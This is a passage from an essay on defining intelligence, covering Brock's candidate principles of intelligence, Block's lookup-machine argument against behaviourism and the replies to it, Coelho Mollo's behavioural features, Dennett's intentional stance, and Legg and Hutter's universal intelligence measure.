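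His second candidate is diverse and active interaction between components. Good software engineers usually limit such interaction. They divide a program into modules that exchange a few simple messages, fixed in advance, so that an error in one module does not spread. Brock objects that such a system copes only with situations its designers foresaw. A new situation may require several components to coordinate a change in what they do, which is possible only if they can exchange information that nobody planned for.

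SCIoI's *Active Interconnections* calls a connection active if it shapes the information passing through it according to the state of the whole system. For example, a robot opening a box might rely on its camera to locate the lid while its hand is in the air. Once the hand has a grip, an active connection could give more weight to the forces on the fingers and use them to correct the camera's estimate of the lid's position. A passive connection would pass on the same kind of signal whether or not the hand had a grip.

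Brock gives the example of a tadpole with an extra eye. When surgeons attach an eye from one tadpole to the tail of another, nerves can grow from the eye into the host's nervous system, and the host begins to respond to light that the new eye receives. Tadpoles have no evolutionary history of eyes on their tails, so the tissue must be able to form useful new connections. A later experiment, *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning*, used a drug to promote nerve growth. Some of the animals then learned to use colour to avoid punishment, and their punishments fell by half between the first and last training sessions. Others did not learn, so this flexibility is unreliable.

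Robots provide more direct evidence that the principle is useful. *A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems* (2024) describes a robot that opens lockboxes, puzzles in which some parts block others. Its designers started with separate components for perception, control and planning, then added connections that change the information these components exchange. In *No Plan but Everything Under Control* (2025), each of the robot's components estimates some fact about the world, and the links between them change with the situation. The robot acts to make whichever changes would bring it closer to its goal. As the links change, it switches subgoals without having planned their order.

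Brock's group also won the first Amazon Picking Challenge, a warehouse-robot contest with 26 teams, scoring almost twice as many points as the runner-up team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. SCIoI attributes much of this success to active interconnections, but a single win is not enough to establish which feature of the robot was responsible.

Brock's third candidate is computation shared between the agent and its environment. SCIoI's *Agent-environment computation* gives the example of drawing a circle in sand with a rope and a stick. The rope holds the radius constant, so the person does not have to judge the distance at every point. Brock suspects that such sharing works best when the same paradigm is available in both the agent and the environment. A hand and a cube can share a task because both obey the same mechanics. He thinks this may be what researchers have been noticing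 when they stress the importance of a body.

### What Brock claims for the proposal, and what he concedes

Brock argues for defining intelligence by mechanism mainly because mechanisms should be easier to describe than behaviour. An agent can behave differently in countless environments without any basic change to its structure. He therefore suggests that the program an intelligent agent runs is much less complex than the behaviour it can produce, though this depends on how one measures the complexity of behaviour.

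Brock also expects his definition to reduce human bias. A definition based on what clever people do might overlook intelligence very different from ours, while his allows for intelligence in groups, societies, cells and genes. But bias can return when researchers choose which systems to study. SCIoI looks for patterns that recur in systems "that we consider intelligent", so misjudging which systems are intelligent could lead researchers to the wrong principles. Studying systems as different as cockatoos, fish schools and robots reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

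Another advantage of the proposal is that it gives many disciplines a common vocabulary. Brock would say that a neuroscientist and a specialist in soft materials study two paradigms that contribute to one kind of intelligence, rather than two kinds of intelligence. They could then ask how best to divide a task between the two paradigms, a question that neither researcher could answer alone.

Brock also expects his principles to help engineers. SCIoI requires any principle of intelligence both to describe how a system produces behaviour and to guide the design of new systems. The soft hand and the lockbox robot suggest that the candidate principles provide useful guidance. This is weaker evidence that they define intelligence, because something can help engineers build intelligent machines without being part of intelligence, as a reliable power supply does.

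Brock writes that his view "cannot be called a definition because it is still missing important information", namely the full list of properties. There may be no such list, because different intelligent agents might rely on different properties, even to produce the same behaviour. Researchers might also keep finding new properties for particular ecological niches without agreeing on a fixed set. In that case, he says, they might have to settle for saying that intelligence is just a form of complex computation. He also allows that a complete understanding of intelligence might show that one paradigm is enough, which would make his first principle unnecessary.

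SCIoI has since expanded the list to eight candidates, including the use of several senses at once and the ability to break a complex task into simpler ones, and expects to add a ninth. It says that new findings could change or eliminate any of them. Brock adds that combining all the principles would not automatically produce something intelligent.

### Whether the principles separate intelligent systems from others

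Brock accepts that a principle of intelligence has to exclude something. He rejects the "similarity principle", that similar things behave similarly, as a way to pick out intelligence because it holds for nearly all physical processes. His own three candidates should be judged by the same test.

According to SCIoI's *Candidate Principles of Intelligence*, a system need not satisfy every principle to be intelligent, but it is not intelligent if it satisfies none. Cars, calculators and thermostats are supposed to satisfy none. Yet a modern car seems to satisfy the first principle, because a digital controller runs the engine while springs let the wheels adapt to bumps without instructions. If a foot that adapts to uneven ground is computing, it is hard to see why a car's suspension is not. Satisfying one principle therefore seems too easy.

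A digestive system fits Brock's principles much better than a car does. The gut has its own nervous system, with between 200 and 600 million neurons according to *Gut consciousness*, more than the spinal cord has. A piece of intestine can produce coordinated waves of movement even when disconnected from the brain and spinal cord. Digestion therefore combines neural and mechanical computation. It also depends on constant exchange with food from the environment. Brock's own evidence for the principle of active interaction includes the finding that transplanted intestines seem less likely to be rejected if the patient receives a liver with them.

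The digestive system thus arguably satisfies all three principles. Brock could accept that it is intelligent, since he already allows for intelligence in cells. *Minding the gut* partly supports this by proposing that the gut's movements are a basis for "proto-cognition". But the heart also has local reflexes and neurons, though far fewer neurons than the gut, and it pumps blood mechanically. If most organs turn out to be intelligent, the principles may describe complex living tissue in general.

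A program that proves theorems raises the opposite problem. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had worked on it for months with Anthropic's model Claude, so the credit does not belong to a program alone. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 are a clearer example. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI obtained most of these several hundred results from a single prompt each.

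Brock would object to calling such a program disembodied, because it runs on chips. Whether it uses several paradigms depends on how one counts them. SCIoI says that deep-learning controllers for robotic hands use only one paradigm, digital computation, and the same would then be true of a language model. But Brock's table lists neural computation as a separate paradigm and includes backpropagation, the usual way to train artificial networks, among the methods for programming it, so a neural network on a digital chip would count as using two.

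The program more plausibly meets the principle of active interaction. A language model's attention heads pass along different information depending on the text so far, which seems to fit SCIoI's description of an active connection. If the program also sends its attempts to a proof checker and revises them when the checker reports an error, it shares some of the work with its environment. Both are digital, so this also fits Brock's suggestion that agent and environment should share a paradigm. A program that wrote out its proofs without such feedback would meet this principle much less plausibly.

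SCIoI's rule therefore admits the theorem prover, and SCIoI mentions "learning models" as examples of synthetic intelligence. A stricter rule requiring all three principles could exclude it while admitting the intestine. Treating intelligence as a matter of degree does not help much either, because counting principles might rank the intestine above a program that solves open problems in mathematics. Brock could say that this looks wrong only to people who take human intellectual work as their standard. He also expects the relevant properties to differ between cells, individuals and societies, so he might refuse to put an organ and a theorem prover on the same scale.

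He could instead tighten the second principle by requiring that the interactions between components let a system cope with situations for which neither evolution nor a designer prepared it. The tadpole with an eye on its tail would qualify, and so would a program that proves theorems unlike any in its training data. The intestine's standard patterns of movement would not be enough for it to qualify. This change would bring the definition closer to the usual judgements about intelligence, but it would do so by adding a condition on what the system can do.

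## Block's argument that the right behaviour is not enough

Definitions like Brock's include a condition on what a system can do. Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) argues that such a condition is not enough by itself for intelligence. Block defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. If he is right, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though one was fully intelligent and the other had no intelligence at all.

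Block's argument relies on an imaginary machine that converses by looking up each reply in a stored list of all sensible conversations. Other philosophers later nicknamed it "Blockhead". Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two pioneers of computing, had already suggested such a machine in 1956 and concluded, much as Block did, that a definition of thinking has to consider "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses". The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) quotes this remark in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He credits Block with the first thorough analysis and reports that almost everyone who hears the argument accepts it, although he does not.

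### Making the behavioural view as strong as possible

Block first improves the behavioural definition of intelligence that he wants to refute. Turing's test depends on a human judge, who might reject an intelligent machine because its style of thought seems mechanical, or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum, who invented the program ELIZA, had a secretary who wanted him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Asking the judge to look for intelligence instead of humanity would not help, because the definition of intelligence would then depend on somebody's judgement of intelligence.

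Block therefore removes the judge and grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can say what makes a reply "sensible" without circularity, though he doubts that they can. He also lets them replace dispositions with capacities, so that a paralysed person still counts as intelligent. On the resulting view, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of messages.

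This version survives the usual objections to behaviourism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach objected that behaviour depends on several mental states at once. Somebody who wants an ice cream will take the one you offer only if they believe it is an ice cream, so nobody can define the desire by behaviour without mentioning beliefs. Hilary Putnam added that a perfect actor could feel pain without ever showing it, or fake every sign of it.

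Such cases work well as counterexamples for pain but badly for intelligence. An intelligent person who acts stupid still has the capacity to reply sensibly. In the reverse case, a stupid system would pretend perfectly to be intelligent, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend that well without being intelligent. Block therefore needed a new kind of counterexample, and his lookup machine is meant to imitate intelligence perfectly without having a mind.

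The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. The behavioural definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so it has to hold in every logically possible case.
2. A machine that finds its replies in a stored list of all sensible conversations is logically possible.
3. This machine would have the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of messages.
4. It would not be intelligent.
5. Therefore, the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.
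6. Other systems with the same capacity are intelligent, and what separates them from the machine is how they process information. Therefore, psychologism is true.

### A conversation with the lookup machine

Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. Keyboards have a limited number of keys and people can type only so fast, so the number of possible typed conversations is finite. In principle, a large team could list them all and discard those in which the machine's replies make no sense. A simpler version of the machine stores a tree of replies. For each message that could open the conversation, the team writes one sensible reply. For each message that could follow that reply, they write another, and so on until the hour is up. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* suggests that they keep the replies consistent by imagining what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bubbles, would say.

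In Block's example, the judge first types "Explain general relativity". The machine finds the branch with exactly those characters and prints the reply stored there, "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." The judge then types "xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!" The team prepared for nonsense too, so the first reply has a branch below it for this message, and the machine prints, "My nephew warned me that you might type some weird messages."

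Block's example stops there, but suppose the judge then asks, "What did I want you to explain?" The machine follows the branch for that question and prints "Relativity, dear." It has only matched one more message, though it seems to remember the start of the conversation. If the judge had first asked about cookery, the machine would now be in another part of the tree, where the team had written "Cookery, dear." The team has worked out in advance everything a person would have to remember, infer or make up.

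McDermott points out that the tree would also need to store timings. Aunt Bubbles would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so answering both questions equally fast would reveal that the machine was not her. The team can fix this by storing a time for each character of every reply.

Block says the lookup machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies that somebody else thought of. The person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question before answering it, but the machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began. Because nobody else is replying while the machine runs, Block can say that the machine itself has the capacity to reply sensibly, while the radio does not.

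Block also thinks the argument extends beyond conversation. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call them unintelligent just for having such eyes. But only a finite number of these pictures exist at any given resolution, so the Martians can receive only a finite number of sequences of them in an hour. A team could in principle list those sequences, along with the inputs from the other senses, and store a suitable movement for each. A robot using this list would act as sensibly as a person in every situation but work entirely by lookup.

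### Why the machine is supposed to be unintelligent

Block's argument depends mostly on the claim that the lookup machine is not intelligent. One objection is that he gives the word "intelligent" a new meaning, since people normally judge intelligence by what somebody can do. Block replies with an example in which Jones seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Everyone who learns this stops taking his play as a sign of intelligence, without having to change the meaning of the word.

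The story suggests that the lookup machine is unintelligent because its cleverness belongs to the programmers. If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. Block denies that this reasoning applies to every machine people build. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as children's intelligence is their own no matter how much their parents did to produce it.

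Block's real reason for calling the machine unintelligent is that its information processing is too simple, not that its cleverness comes from its programmers. In a footnote, he says it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He thinks it lacks a "richness" that may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. Block admits that he cannot say much more than this, but he thinks he does not need to, because a definition of life that made paper clips alive would be wrong even if nobody could offer a better one.

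The paper-clip comparison is fair only if the lookup machine is an equally clear case. The chess story makes the machine seem a clearer case than it is, because most people's reaction to Jones depends on his copying grandmasters, and the accidental machine copies nobody. Without that story, the argument rests on the judgement that matching messages against a list is too simple a process to count as thinking, however long the list is. Most people share that judgement, but a committed behaviourist can reject it.

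Another critic might ask what Block would say if it turned out that people work by lookup too. Block compares this to asking atheists what they would say if they discovered that they were God. They would have to accept that God exists, but the mere possibility is no reason to give up atheism now. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people do not work by lookup, and nobody could have stored in our heads replies to arguments we have only just heard.

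### The size of the list

The machine would be absurdly large. Block takes an estimate from the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100. The number of possible conversations is then

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller, because it needs only one reply to each message. If the judge writes half of the 100 sentences, the tree has about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 complete paths, which is still hopeless.

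McDermott's estimate is much higher because he allows messages of up to 500 characters, including invented words. After he restricts the judge mostly to 10,000 common words, he still counts about 10^367 possible messages for a single turn. By comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 10^185 cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is far smaller than any particle). For an hour's conversation, his tree has more than 10^17,000 positions.

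Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. In 1981 he speculated that it might also be physically possible, if some part of the universe contained infinitely divisible matter that could store unlimited information in a space the size of a head. By 1995 he said that it was only logically possible.

A behaviourist could respond that the definition is a law of psychology rather than a truth about a concept. Block replies that the limits on storage come from physics. In a world with different physics, people could have exactly the same psychology as they do now and live alongside a lookup machine. The machine would have the capacity to reply sensibly without being intelligent, even though no law of human psychology had changed. So the behavioural definition cannot be one of those laws.

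Block also considers the more modest claim that intelligence and the capacity to reply sensibly always go together in our world. If they do, something ought to explain why. Suppose the explanation is that intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, and that anything with this structure can reply sensibly. Block thinks we should then identify intelligence with the structure and treat the capacity as one of its effects. This is a strong argument against inferring a behavioural definition from the reliability of a behavioural test, but a weaker one against someone who wants only the test.

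### Two ways to repair the behavioural definition

Any particular lookup machine eventually runs out of replies, because its programmers have to know how long the conversation will last. A behaviourist could therefore require an intelligent system to be able to converse for any length of time. Block objects that people cannot do this either, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. The behaviourist may reply that people stop for irrelevant reasons, such as boredom, lack of memory and death, and could otherwise go on forever. The lookup machine could not, because its limit comes from its list of replies.

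Block accepts this difference but thinks it supports his side. To state it, the behaviourist has to distinguish the mechanisms for understanding language from those that supply memory and motivation, and say how the first would work if memory and motivation never ran out. This is a theory about what goes on inside a person, and it could be false, because memory and language might be too closely bound together for anyone to extend one without changing the other.

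Setting aside death alone would avoid some of this theorising, but it might exclude people. If the brain cannot erase old memories, an immortal person's memory would eventually fill up, and normal conversation would stop. The lookup machine might even do as well as an immortal person. If people could remember only 200 years of conversation, programmers could store a conversation that looped back to its beginning after 1,000 years without anyone noticing.

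Block's charge that this repair concedes psychologism is somewhat harsh, because his own capacity version already mentions internal states, and he allowed behaviourists to describe those states in physical terms. Behaviourists might try to describe unlimited memory in the same way. But they would still need to know which parts of the system to extend and which to leave alone, and they could not learn this from behaviour alone.

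Another repair uses Newell and Simon's idea that intelligence has to prevent search from growing exponentially. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested this repair to Block at a conference in 1978. It defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) observes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that the lookup machine's size explodes, not its search time. Following a path down the tree is quick, but each extra exchange multiplies the number of paths that the machine has to store. Ruling out exponential storage therefore rules out memorising every answer.

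Block says this amendment to the definition is enough to make his point, because two systems with the same capacity can now differ in intelligence according to how they produce their replies. By his standard, that makes the amended definition a form of psychologism, even though it sets very few requirements for the process. Dennett told Block that he accepted this definition.

Block also thinks the amended definition is bad. If it requires a system to avoid exponential growth altogether, it may exclude people, because their brains might only postpone that growth long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some version of the lookup machine might qualify. He suggests that a version with an 850-word vocabulary, a smaller tree and a stock of tricks like ELIZA's might converse as well as an ordinary person who gets bored, mishears and changes the subject.

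Block's last objection is that new counterexamples would keep appearing. One is a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the results to move a robot exactly as you would move. Simulating another year means solving the same equations more times, so nothing has to grow exponentially. Block suspects this computer would not be thinking either, and he says much the same about one that follows a description of your psychology. These examples are much less convincing than the lookup machine, because the computer works through every step that leads to your reply. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that the claim about such simulations "goes too far", although its hedges might make it literally true.

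### Could the table have a mind?

McDermott denies that the lookup machine is clearly unintelligent. He imagines that cognitive science has succeeded and somebody has written a program that accurately models the mind of Aunt Bertha, the relative in Block's 1981 paper. Leaving consciousness aside, he assumes that this program has beliefs and intelligence if Aunt Bertha does. The program repeatedly reads a message, works out a reply from its beliefs, and updates them.

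Programmers often use a compiler, software that translates a program into a form that the computer can run. Compilers also rewrite programs to make them faster, for example by replacing a loop with a longer series of instructions that gives the same results. McDermott shows that similar rewriting, with no regard for cost, could turn the Aunt Bertha program into a lookup table:

- The compiler creates a separate branch for every message that the judge could type.
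- Within each branch it knows what the message is, so it can work out the reply in advance and put the finished reply in place of the instructions for producing it.
- It does the same for every message that could come next, and continues until each branch has used up the hour.

The program's beliefs disappear during these steps. If a judge said his name was Pradeep, the original program would store the name and retrieve it later. In the final version, every branch that follows this message already has "Pradeep" written into the replies that need it, so the program doesn't have to store the name. McDermott proves that the result is equivalent to Block's table. No step changes what the program would say, and he sees no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent. He concludes that the table may be an optimised version of a mind, with the same mental states.

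The lack of a clear point at which intelligence disappears proves little, since it could disappear gradually, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time. The rewriting also preserves only behaviour. Someone who believes in psychologism thinks that intelligence can disappear while behaviour stays the same, so they have no reason to accept that the final program keeps the intelligence of the first.

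McDermott's own argument about how people could build the table raises a further difficulty. He says that if actors imagined every conversation and recorded Aunt Bertha's replies, the table would only transmit their intelligence after a delay, like a very slow radio. He therefore rules out such tables and relies on the compiler, which has no mind. But to fill in the replies, the compiler has to work through what the Aunt Bertha program would do in every possible conversation. If that program thinks, the table seems to record its thinking just as the other table recorded the actors'. McDermott needs a reason to treat the two tables differently, and the compiler's lack of a mind does not seem to be enough.

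McDermott is more persuasive about why the machine seems so stupid. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare it to a person who can find square roots only by looking them up. McDermott replies that people picture a clerk who searches the table without understanding it, and then attribute the clerk's ignorance to the whole machine, which contains no clerk. A diagram of the tree also doesn't show that a system is simple, because one could draw such a tree for any deterministic computer that runs for an hour, including one that reasons about each reply. This point fits well with psychologism, since two computers with the same tree can differ in how they get from one position to the next.

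### Could the fault lie in what the machine says?

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the lookup machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. He argues that the example supports a version of behaviourism, and he follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, there could be "chaos inside".

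A behaviourist might argue that people use words to deal with the things around them as well as to answer other words. Somebody who understands "the window is open" can look at the window, close it, or change their mind when someone else closes it. The lookup machine can print the sentence but can do none of these things. Nor can it discuss this morning's news unless the programmers predicted it. Block replies to the point about news that an intelligent castaway might also know nothing of the last twenty-five years, but a castaway can still talk about the island.

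A behaviourist who argues this way must still address Block's robot, which has stored movements for every possible sequence of sights and sounds. It would look at the window and close it exactly when a person would. If the robot is unintelligent, the reason cannot be its range of behaviour, which is the same as a person's. If it is intelligent, the behaviourist has to accept that a machine working entirely by lookup can be intelligent. The appeal to linguistic behaviour is therefore much stronger against the typing machine than against the robot.

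### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Shieber accepts that Block is "right in principle" but thinks Turing's test can survive the argument. He says critics of the test think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a child can fake the symptoms to stay at home, while supporters think it is like fluency in Italian. If somebody has talked to you in perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say they were only faking fluency.

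Shieber's solution uses the idea of an interactive proof from theoretical computer science. In such a proof, a questioner becomes almost certain that a claim is true by asking another party unpredictable questions, without examining how that party works. A long enough conversation could similarly make us almost certain that a machine has a general capacity to reply sensibly. It could also show that the machine had not memorised all its answers, provided that no physically possible memory could hold all the answers it would need. The proof is statistical rather than logical, but Shieber thinks the difference does not matter in practice.

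The strength of this argument depends on how soon a memorising machine would run out of space. With Block's figure of 10^15 possible sentences, there are 10^180 possible conversations of twelve sentences. Even if every cubic Planck length in the observable universe could store one conversation, the universe could not hold all the conversations of thirteen sentences. Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), shortens the limit by accounting for the time information takes to travel. A larger memory takes up more space, so a stored reply may be too far away to arrive in time. In the blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber concludes that no memorising machine could pass a test of more than a few seconds.

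Shieber's argument is a good reason to trust a long conversation as evidence that a machine is not a lookup table. But it does not answer Block's objection to the behavioural definition, because Block never claimed that anyone could build the machine. Shieber uses the conversation as evidence about the process behind it, as someone who accepts psychologism would want to.

The physical limits rule out a complete table but not a program that combines memorised replies with general rules, such as Block's version with a small tree and a stock of tricks. McDermott objects that a few tricks would hardly reduce a table of more than 10^17,000 positions, and that anyone who found enough of them would have solved hard problems in artificial intelligence. The program would then be much less obviously unintelligent. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and he allows that another argument might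 still show that the test is not sufficient.

### The Martians

Block argues that psychologism allows beings who think very differently from us to be intelligent. He imagines Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. We trade with them and write for their journals, and then psychologists from both planets discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. The differences are like those between two machines that draw conclusions from English sentences. One applies rules of inference directly to the English. The other first translates each sentence into an artificial language that makes its logical form plain, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to decide, because of such differences, that the Martians were not intelligent.

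The Martians and the lookup machine are compatible because psychologism, as Block defends it, rules out at least one kind of process as a source of intelligent behaviour but does not require all intelligent behaviour to come from the same kind. Block doubts that any single kind of processing produces all intelligent behaviour, beyond the minimum of richness that the lookup machine lacks. His argument therefore gives little support to Newell and Simon's claim that intelligence requires symbols, or to Brock's hope of finding properties that all intelligent computations share. Someone could accept the whole argument and still define intelligence as the capacity to behave sensibly by any means except looking up the answers.

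This tolerance is in some tension with what Block says about the meaning of "intelligent". To answer the charge that he is redefining the word, he appeals to Putnam's view that something can look exactly like gold or a tiger without being gold or a tiger, because it does not belong to the same scientific kind as the usual examples. The usual examples of intelligence are people. If their information processing defines the kind, the Martians belong to it only if it is broad enough to include very different ways of reasoning. It must also exclude the lookup machine, and Block's idea of richness is too vague to determine the boundary.

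## The case for defining intelligence by behaviour

Block could not say how rich a process has to be before it counts as intelligent. Behavioural definitions avoid this question because they accept any process that produces the right behaviour. Their defenders see this as an advantage, since researchers need some way to recognise intelligent systems before they can find out how those systems work.

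### Recognising intelligence before explaining it

Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, develops this argument from inside SCIoI, Brock's research cluster. He argues that a notion of intelligence shared by psychologists, animal researchers and AI researchers should not favour one species, or living things over machines, and should leave open whether different mechanisms can produce intelligence. It should also build on the way scientists already use the word, and pick out something that "cognition" and "rationality" do not already cover. A notion that named a particular mechanism would violate these requirements, so he bases his on behaviour.

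Scientists disagree about the definition of intelligence, but Coelho Mollo finds that most of their definitions mention at least one of four features. He calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough:

- general, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, meaning that it changes appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, meaning appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
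- adaptive, meaning that it changes appropriately in light of what has happened to the system before.

A program that only recognises objects in photographs is not general enough to count as intelligent, however accurate it is. Success by luck doesn't count as intelligent behaviour either. Generality and flexibility come in degrees, so Coelho Mollo sets a vague threshold below which a system is not intelligent at all. Without a threshold, nearly every organism and machine would be slightly intelligent, and calling bacteria intelligent would add little to calling them cognitive. Deep Blue falls below the threshold because its behaviour, though perhaps rational, is limited to chess.

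Researchers looking for the mechanisms of intelligence need to know which systems to examine, and they can use four observable features to identify them. Coelho Mollo then tests the popular hypothesis that these systems all compute with internal representations (states that stand for things in the environment). He finds it too broad, because habits and other inflexible behaviour also involve representations. On a narrower version, intelligent systems can store representations, reuse them and combine them in new ways. He thinks this may explain the most general and flexible behaviour, while something more like a map may be enough for an animal that only has to find its way around. As with Newell and Simon's hypothesis, this one can be tested only because the definition of intelligence does not already include the mechanism.

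This argument gives good reason to start with behaviour, but less reason to define intelligence by behaviour alone. Researchers can identify something by its symptoms and later define it by its cause, as they did with cholera. Coelho Mollo calls his list of symptoms an "operational" characterisation and denies that it is a strict definition. He also accepts that researchers might one day discover a set of computations that is necessary and sufficient for intelligence, in which case they could drop the rule against naming a mechanism. Brock could therefore use the four features to choose which systems to study and still define intelligence by what he found inside them.

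### Goals as a matter of prediction

Goal-directedness is the hardest of the four features to observe. A dropped stone reliably reaches the ground, but nobody thinks it is trying to. If a goal-directed system differed from the stone by having a goal stored inside it, a behavioural account would have to refer to the system's internals as well as its behaviour.

Daniel Dennett offers a way round this in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. One can use physics, as with the stone. One can assume that it will work as its designer intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. Or one can assume that it has beliefs and goals and will do whatever makes sense in light of them, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. Somebody playing against a chess computer can't predict its moves from its circuits, and has little chance of predicting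 them from its program. But they can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and can see that its queen is under attack.

On Dennett's view, having beliefs and goals is just being a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail by attributing beliefs and goals to it. A stone does not qualify, because assuming that it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing that physics does not predict as easily. A thermostat is a borderline case. We can predict its behaviour by assuming that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but we can predict it just as well from simple facts about its design.

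One worry is that goals then exist only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett replies by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. Watching a stockbroker order shares by telephone, they could predict exactly how his fingers would move as he dialled and how his vocal cords would vibrate. But they would miss that countless other movements and sounds could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Dennett thinks this pattern is real, because anyone who overlooks it needs much more computation to make a large class of predictions.

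This lets us interpret Coelho Mollo's phrase "goals that the system plausibly has" without inspecting the system's insides. It does not show that intelligence consists of behaviour alone, and Dennett did not believe that it does. He told Block he was willing to add a condition that rules out exponential storage.

### A score over all environments

Coelho Mollo's features are qualitative, but Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns similar ideas into a formula. It informally defines intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

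In their framework, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns the reward differs between environments. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal with treats. In a narrow sense the animal only ever wants treats, but it may have to solve a puzzle to get them. The formula is

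Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent's policy, the complete rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, described by a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after every possible history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
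- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent would collect in that environment, on average.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

The term 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment and halves with every extra bit of complexity. There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights are impossible. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think an intelligent agent should favour simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but its next value is 58. Both continuations fit the data, but intelligence tests mark 10 as correct.

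A toy version with only two environments shows how the score works. In each round, the agent presses a left or right button for a possible reward, which starts at 1/2 and halves every round. The "left" environment gives the reward whenever the agent presses left. The "switch" environment, adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's examples, gives it whenever the agent presses a different button from the round before, so it gives nothing in the first round. If the shortest programs for these environments are 3 and 5 bits long (real ones would be longer), the environments' weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

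An agent that always presses left earns all the reward in the left environment and none in the switch environment. An agent that alternates, starting with left, earns 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 in the left environment and 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 in the switch environment.

| Agent | Reward in "left" | Reward in "switch" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0 = 0.125 |
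| Alternates | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/8 × 2/3 + 1/32 × 1/2 ≈ 0.099 |

An agent that learned would beat both. It could press left in the first round, then keep pressing left if it got a prize and start alternating if it didn't. It would earn the maximum in each environment and score about 0.141. With more environments, any fixed habit fails in most of them, so a high score requires learning.

Specialised systems score badly on this measure because it emphasises generality. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score, since chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They even rank it below a crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

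Averaging over environments also deals with luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. He hands over the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent person will be saying yes every time, but the man has decided to shoot anybody who says yes to the thirteenth. Somebody who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, and their formula gives a higher score to an agent that says yes, as long as environments with such a trap are more complex than those without one.

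### Why nobody can calculate the exact score

No computer program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, you would have to know what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. There are also infinitely many environments, so any real test can only use a sample.

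Legg and Hutter accept this because they distinguish a definition from a test. They compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could have built a sequence that followed an obvious rule and still passed them all. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) later described a prototype test that estimates the score from a sample of environments.

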